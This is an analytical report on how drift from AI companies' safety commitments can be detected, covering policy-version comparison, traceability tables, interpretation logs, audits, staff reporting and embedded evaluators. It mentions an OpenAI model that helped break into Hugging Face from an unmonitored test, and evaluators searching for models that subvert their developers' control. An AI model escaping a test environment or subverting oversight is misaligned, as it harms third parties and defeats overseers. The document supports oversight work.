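An invented example shows how misleading the result can be. Suppose a company makes 100 decisions in a year about how to apply its commitments. Of these, 80 follow the commitments faithfully, 5 openly weaken them, and 15 weaken them without anyone outside noticing. Journalists report the 5 open changes and 2 faithful decisions that delayed a launch. Decisions that weaken a commitment then make up 71 percent of those reported (5 of 7), but 20 percent of all those the company made.

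Suppose a second company follows 10 commitments, openly weakens 5 and lets 85 slip. Journalists could easily publish the same seven stories about it, even though it weakened or let slip 90 percent of its commitments. The stories make the first company look much worse than it is and the second look better, and a reader can't tell the two apart.

Hidden drift leaves nothing to report until something goes wrong, so more news coverage wouldn't solve this. One of OpenAI's most capable models helped break into Hugging Face, which is how outsiders learned that OpenAI had not been monitoring it during a test. If the model had stayed inside the test environment, the gap in monitoring would probably not have appeared in any of these studies.

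## How drift can be detected

Drift is hard to see from both inside and outside an organization. Researchers have studied the reasons mostly through accidents, because accident investigations leave detailed records of what people believed beforehand.

### Why insiders miss it

In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan examined why NASA launched the space shuttle Challenger in January 1986. The failure of a rubber seal led to the deaths of all seven people on board. Hot gas had damaged such seals on several flights since 1981, although the design allowed for no damage. Each time, engineers studied the damage, found reasons to think it was within a safe margin, and recorded it as an acceptable risk. They judged later damage against what they had already accepted. Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance. She found that managers had mostly followed NASA's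 rules, so an inspector checking the paperwork would have found little wrong.

Scott Snook, a former US Army officer, described a different process in *Friendly Fire* (2000). In April 1994, two American fighters shot down two American helicopters over northern Iraq, killing 26 people. Under the written orders, fighters were supposed to check the no-fly zone before other aircraft entered. But helicopter crews had got used to flying in before this check, and they used a different radio frequency and identification code from the fighters. These habits caused no trouble for almost three years. The fighter pilots still assumed that everyone followed the orders, so they didn't expect to meet friendly helicopters. Snook used the term "practical drift" for this gradual separation of local habits from written rules.

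Safety researchers also distinguish work as imagined from work as done, a difference Erik Hollnagel explains in *Safety-I and Safety-II* (2014). People who write procedures imagine standard conditions, while people who do the work adjust to missing tools, conflicting goals and lack of time. These adjustments usually work, so nobody reports them. A manager may therefore sincerely tell an outsider that staff follow the procedure when they do not.

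NASA's engineers kept seeing the warning signs and got used to them, so they needed a reviewer who hadn't accepted the earlier damage. In Iraq, nobody responsible for the whole operation compared the orders with what the helicopter crews did each day. An AI developer could make either mistake. Its evaluators might excuse one ambiguous test score and use it as the baseline for the next model, or its engineers might launch a tool without connecting it to the monitoring system.

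### Comparing versions of a text

The easiest way to look for weakened commitments is to compare an old version of a framework with a new one. Anyone can do this if the company keeps both versions public, as Anthropic does. The table compares version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from February 2026, with version 3.4, from July.

| Subject | February 2026 | July 2026 | What the changelog says |
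|---|---|---|---|
| Internal criticism of Risk Reports | Comes from "separate internal reviewers" | Anthropic will "solicit comprehensive internal feedback" | Mentions a change in how Anthropic uses feedback |
| Staff who receive the fully unredacted report | Everyone with regular clearance | At least 200 employees | States the change and the reason |
| Internal models the report must cover | Those adding significant risk at any threshold, including weapons | Those adding significant risk from misalignment or automated research | Doesn't mention dropping weapons |
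| Redactions in the public report | No duty to disclose each one | Anthropic discloses that each one exists | States the change |

Each change has a possible justification. Feedback from many colleagues may be better than a review by a few, and an internal model is less likely to help outsiders build weapons. But the policy no longer requires reviewers who are separate from the report's authors. The changelog lists the switch to feedback under April. Anthropic's public update page for that month described two other changes and "smaller edits for style and clarity", so someone who relied on that page would have missed the switch.

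Comparing versions of a policy can't reveal that a safeguard has stopped working or that a company has reinterpreted an unchanged sentence, as OpenAI did with its misalignment clause. Comparison is also hardest when a policy changes the most. Anthropic's update page links to a marked-up comparison for most of its small revisions but not for version 3.0, which replaced most of the policy. Once readers find a change, they still have to judge it by its timing, the reasons for it and what replaced the old text.

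### Linking each clause to a test and a decision

In 2024, after finding several cases where it hadn't followed its policy exactly, Anthropic concluded that it needed to improve how it tracked compliance. One way to track compliance is with a traceability table, which links each clause of a policy to an owner, a test, a result and a decision. Developers of aircraft software keep similar records connecting each requirement to the code and tests that cover it.

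Take the invented promise not to release a model that can carry out a serious cyberattack on its own "unless effective monitoring is in place". By December, the company's table might look like this:

| Part of the clause | Owner | Test | Latest result | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "release" | Head of policy | Does anyone outside the company have access? | Yes, 10,000 preview customers (3 March) | Counts as a release (4 March) |
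| "serious cyberattack on its own" | Evaluation lead | At least 3 successes in 20 attempts | 5 successes (10 March) | Over the threshold (12 March) |
| "effective monitoring": coverage | Security lead | The classifier reads every conversation | 60 percent (1 December) | None |
| "effective monitoring": response | Nobody | A person sees each alert within ten minutes | 9 minutes (15 March) | Accepted (16 March) |

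The last two rows show the drift. The classifier has failed its test, and nobody has decided what to do about it. Nobody has measured response times since March, and the employee who used to measure them has presumably moved on. Neither problem would appear in the framework or in a launch report from the spring.

A traceability table needs reliable data and someone with the authority to demand an answer when a cell is empty. Ideally, results come straight from the monitoring system. If owners type them in before each audit, the table will soon describe the work as people imagine it rather than as they do it. The table also doesn't show whether a test is any good, since a headcount of security staff would fill a row as easily as the result of a staged theft.

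Alongside the table, the company should keep an interpretation log, a dated record of how it reads each unclear phrase. Each entry should list the question, the chosen reading, the rejected alternatives, who made the decision, and why. If the company writes the entry before it knows a model's results, it can't choose the reading to suit them. Staff often see preliminary results before then, so the entry should also record what they already knew.

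A company can keep the log confidential and still prove later that nobody rewrote it. For each entry, it computes a cryptographic hash, a short code that would change if anyone altered a word, and gives the code to an outsider the day the entry is written. In a dispute, the company shows the outsider the entry, and the outsider checks that it gives the same code.

Anthropic's July 2026 changelog contains something close to a log entry. According to the changelog, even a large speedup from AI tools would not cross Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research if it only offset a slowdown in other sources of progress, because the threshold is meant to capture the start of dramatic self-improvement. This reading is narrow, but it is dated and explained, and outsiders can apply it.

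In November, in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) compared the published findings of METR's latest study of Anthropic with the July policy and concluded that Anthropic already seemed to have crossed the threshold. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the study or see the confidential evidence. That same week, in a filing for its stock market listing, Anthropic wrote only that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. The July wording doesn't settle who is right, but both assessments use the same definition.

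A log omits any question nobody thought to ask. A company can also write entries so vague that they allow any later decision, and lawyers may discourage precise ones because a court could order the company to hand them over. So a regulator that wants honest logs should probably treat an early, reasonable entry as evidence of good faith.

### Reviewing compliance

About once a year, Anthropic commissions an outside review of whether it followed the main procedures in its policy. A reviewer can check that a Risk Report came out on time, that the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust approved it when required, and that someone investigated each staff complaint. These checks require dated records but little technical knowledge, and a missed step is hard to explain away.

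The same reviewer would probably have passed much of what happened at NASA, where people followed the procedure to a bad conclusion. In a procedural review at Anthropic, the reviewer could confirm that 16 employees had answered a survey about Claude Opus 4.6 but not notice that the questions were skewed. The policy doesn't require Anthropic to publish these reviews, and the company doesn't appear to have published one. The closest public equivalent is its own list of lapses from 2024.

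In a substantive review, reviewers check whether the company's conclusions were right. METR did this for Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report, with access to a private version and much other unpublished data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026) agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

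*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's report. In the public version, Anthropic reported that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by a factor of less than 2. In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2 and thought this was more likely too high than too low, though it also considered a figure above 2 "plausible". METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

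Anthropic's public statement matched its best estimate, so it wasn't false. But it left out how close that estimate was to the threshold, which made the company seem more certain than it was. Only someone who had both versions could have noticed the omission.

The policy didn't clearly guarantee this review. Review is compulsory only if a model crosses the AI research threshold, which Williams and Freund call "a very high bar", and Anthropic judges whether a model has crossed it. If Anthropic wrongly concludes that a model is under the threshold, it has no duty to have anyone check that conclusion. The trust can still request a review, but the protection then depends on the trust suspecting a mistake.

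### Reports from staff

Employees can notice a disconnected safeguard months before an outside reviewer arrives. Anthropic lets them report suspected violations of its policy anonymously or by name. It promises to investigate promptly, protect those who report from retaliation and update the board every quarter, including on complaints it finds unsubstantiated. If a complaint concerns the Responsible Scaling Officer, at least one board member must receive it.

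In February 2026, Anthropic added a way for staff to ask informally whether something might be a violation. This is useful because a diluted reading of a commitment often looks reasonable, and an engineer may not want to accuse a colleague of breaking a rule that neither fully understands. The company would also learn from the questions which clauses confuse people.

The channel covers a narrow subject. AIWI, a group that supports whistleblowers in the AI industry, pointed out that an earlier published version of the policy did not cover all illegal or improper conduct. Anthropic handled other complaints under separate policies that were not public at the time. An employee who finds a problem may therefore have to work out which document it violates to know where to report it.

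Reporting also requires someone to see the evidence and recognize it as a problem. Anthropic's policy relies on employees who have read the unredacted Risk Report to object if the public version is misleading. Since July, Anthropic has only had to give the unredacted report to 200 people, although other staff with regular clearance get a version with few redactions. Anthropic's reasons are that it is growing and some of the information is very sensitive. That is understandable, but fewer people can now make the comparison that METR made.

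A more basic difficulty is that people don't report what they have come to regard as normal. New employees may be the best source of reports, since they have read the policy recently and haven't yet learned which parts their colleagues ignore. A company could ask each of them after two months what surprised them. If it doesn't ask, an absence of complaints could mean that nothing is wrong, that nobody has noticed, or that staff are afraid to speak up.

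### Reconstructing past decisions

After an accident, investigators can follow a decision across several teams and find a gap that no single team could see. They need messages, test logs and drafts that the company might otherwise delete, which is why the state attorneys general asked OpenAI to preserve its records after the Hugging Face intrusion. They also need to interview people who may fear being blamed.

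Reconstruction has two serious weaknesses. It usually begins only after something has gone wrong, and investigators who know the outcome tend to think the warning signs were clearer than they were. A company can reduce both problems by selecting past decisions at random, including ones that led to no harm, and asking outsiders to judge each one using only the information available at the time.

Suppose a company and a panel of outside readers each judge whether 20 of the company's past decisions complied with its framework. The company finds 18 compliant and the panel finds 12.

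| | Outsiders: compliant | Outsiders: not compliant |
|---|---|---|
| Company: compliant | 12 | 6 |
| Company: not compliant | 0 | 2 |

They agree on 14 of the 20 decisions, or 70 percent. Two groups that approve most decisions will often agree by chance. If they judged independently at these rates, both would find a decision compliant 54 percent of the time (0.9 × 0.6) and both would find it non-compliant 4 percent of the time (0.1 × 0.4). The expected agreement is therefore 58 percent.

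Cohen's kappa measures how much of the possible agreement beyond chance the two groups achieved. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Here it is (0.70 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58), or about 0.29, which is low. If the groups had the same evidence, the most likely reason for the disagreement is that the framework is ambiguous.

In all six disagreements, the company found the decision compliant and the outsiders didn't. If each disagreement were equally likely to go either way, all six would go the same way only about 3 percent of the time (2 × 0.5^6). Ambiguity alone would produce some disagreements in each direction, so a one-sided pattern suggests that the company has been diluting its commitments.

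If an outside panel disagrees with a company's reading of a commitment, the company may have drifted, or the panel may have been too strict or misunderstood the technical details. A second, independent panel would help distinguish these explanations. The commitment's wording is probably unclear if the two panels disagree with each other as often as with the company. If they agree with each other but not with the company, the company needs to explain its reading. Both panels could still share a bias, so the company should be able to reply to each judgement.

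These numbers are unreliable with so few cases. If disagreements were equally likely to go either way, a split at least as uneven as five favouring the company and one going against it would occur about 22 percent of the time, so such a split is weak evidence of bias. Kappa can also mislead when nearly every decision is compliant. If each side finds one violation among the 20 decisions, but they pick different ones, they agree on 90 percent of decisions and kappa is slightly below zero. The company should therefore publish the full table and the disputed cases along with the score.

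### The plans for outside auditing in 2026

Until recently, outside evaluators mostly tested finished models shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this testing could not have caught the Hugging Face intrusion, which arose much earlier in development. Such testing also can't show whether a company's monitoring covers every internal use of a model.

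METR tried a broader approach in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Participating companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to unpublished information about how they used and monitored AI. METR assessed each company as a whole and designed the exercise to be repeated periodically. Repeated assessments could reveal drift that a single assessment can't.

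In September, several chief executives went further and called for "embedded" evaluators to work inside their companies. Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed giving them "employee-like access" to verify that companies were following "safety practices and commitments" (Rubio-Licht, 2026, *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*). OpenAI's Sam Altman promised the same kind of access on 12 September. OpenAI also backed the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House proposal that would require embedded evaluators.

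OpenAI announced its first agreements on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The assessors, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, all study the behaviour or inner workings of AI models. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months to look for signs that models try to subvert the company's control during training, tests and internal use. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI's own alignment tests detect behaviour such as deception.

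This is far more access than outsiders usually get, but less than employees have. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, said only two of the four organizations seemed to be allowed to talk to staff. None can read the company's internal Slack messages, which might show how staff interpret a rule when they aren't writing for a reviewer.

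OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the pilot and the choice of assessors but thinks it falls short of Altman's promise. He notes that OpenAI presented the pilot as meeting its White House commitments, which it plausibly does, but didn't mention Altman's stronger promise.

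OpenAI's promise to let outsiders check on commitments became narrower within about nine weeks. The restrictions will look like a sensible way to start if OpenAI widens access after the pilot, but it will have diluted the pledge if the pilot's terms become permanent.

The Straits Times reports in *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) that the three companies are also planning an industry standards body, and that OpenAI confirmed the plan in September. Stan (2026) writes in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that the companies had first wanted federal oversight. They plan to model the body on FINRA, the American brokerage industry's self-regulator.

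The fullest account is 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese summary of reporting by The Information. The planned authority could start work at the end of 2026 or early in 2027. It would accredit auditors, set rules for reporting incidents and specify how developers should carry out their earlier voluntary commitments. A shared reading of those commitments would be valuable because it would stop each company from choosing its own. But the companies would also help decide what their promises mean and who is qualified to check them. FINRA at least works under a federal regulator that approves its rules, and most American brokers have to join it, whereas the AI authority's membership is still undecided.

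### When audits become symbolic

An audit can itself become a symbolic structure. A regulator could accept the presence of embedded assessors as uncritically as some judges accepted employers' grievance procedures. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, told Rubio-Licht that evaluations could become "a checkbox exercise" unless companies had to fix what evaluators found. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that such evaluations "may not amount to much" if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on decisions.

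The objection is a good reason to design audits carefully, but not to skip them. METR's reviews of Anthropic have already found a skewed survey, weaknesses in the company's monitoring and a public statement that was more confident than the private one. Whether other audits are as useful will depend mainly on four choices.

Auditors' access determines whether they see how work is actually done or only how it is imagined. Apollo proposes that developers state specific safety claims for evaluators to try to verify or falsify. For example, a developer might claim that it monitors every internal use of a model. An auditor could disprove this in an afternoon by choosing systems at random and questioning the engineers who run them, but probably couldn't if shown only systems the company had prepared.

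The auditor's income matters too. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, calls for evaluators that aren't owned by AI companies, do no other significant business with them and are paid the same whatever they find. Even an auditor who meets these conditions may worry about being invited back. The best evidence comes from a field experiment on industrial pollution in Gujarat, India, which Esther Duflo and colleagues described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013). Normally, each factory chose and paid its own auditor. When the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others recheck some of their readings, the auditors reported more truthfully and the factories polluted less. Pollution is easier to measure than AI risk, but a similar fund could pay AI auditors.

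A finding has consequences when the company has a duty to respond to it. The Belfer Center's count suggests that companies seldom document a specific fix for problems that outsiders report. Its researchers recommend formal procedures for responding, fixing the problem and verifying the fix. A company could have 30 days to either accept a finding and set a date for the repair, or reject it with reasons. The auditor would then return to check. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends clear routes for escalating findings that the company ignores. It also recommends continuous assessment and detailed public reports at least every three months.

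Publication is the hardest of the four, because a full report could help attackers or competitors. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. That is reasonable for a security flaw if the delay has a fixed limit. Without that limit, a company could delay an embarrassing report indefinitely.

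A company can withhold a lot from the published version of even a serious audit. In METR's other November report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to keep it from helping other developers. But METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, disclose the redactions and list which important evidence it couldn't discuss. Apollo negotiated a similar right to explain the limits of its work at OpenAI. These disclosures tell readers how much they still have to rely on the auditor's judgement.

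Embedded auditors may also lose their independence. After months of working with the same engineers, they may start to accept the same excuses the engineers do, so companies should rotate them or have newcomers recheck some of their work.

A company can also test its auditors directly. Suppose its board secretly plants ten harmless lapses, such as an unmonitored dummy server, and the auditors find seven. If they also find 14 real lapses, a rough estimate is 20 real lapses in total (14 / 0.7), of which six remain hidden. This assumes that real lapses are as easy to find as planted ones. They are probably harder to find, because the people who made them may not know they are there, so six is likely to be an underestimate.
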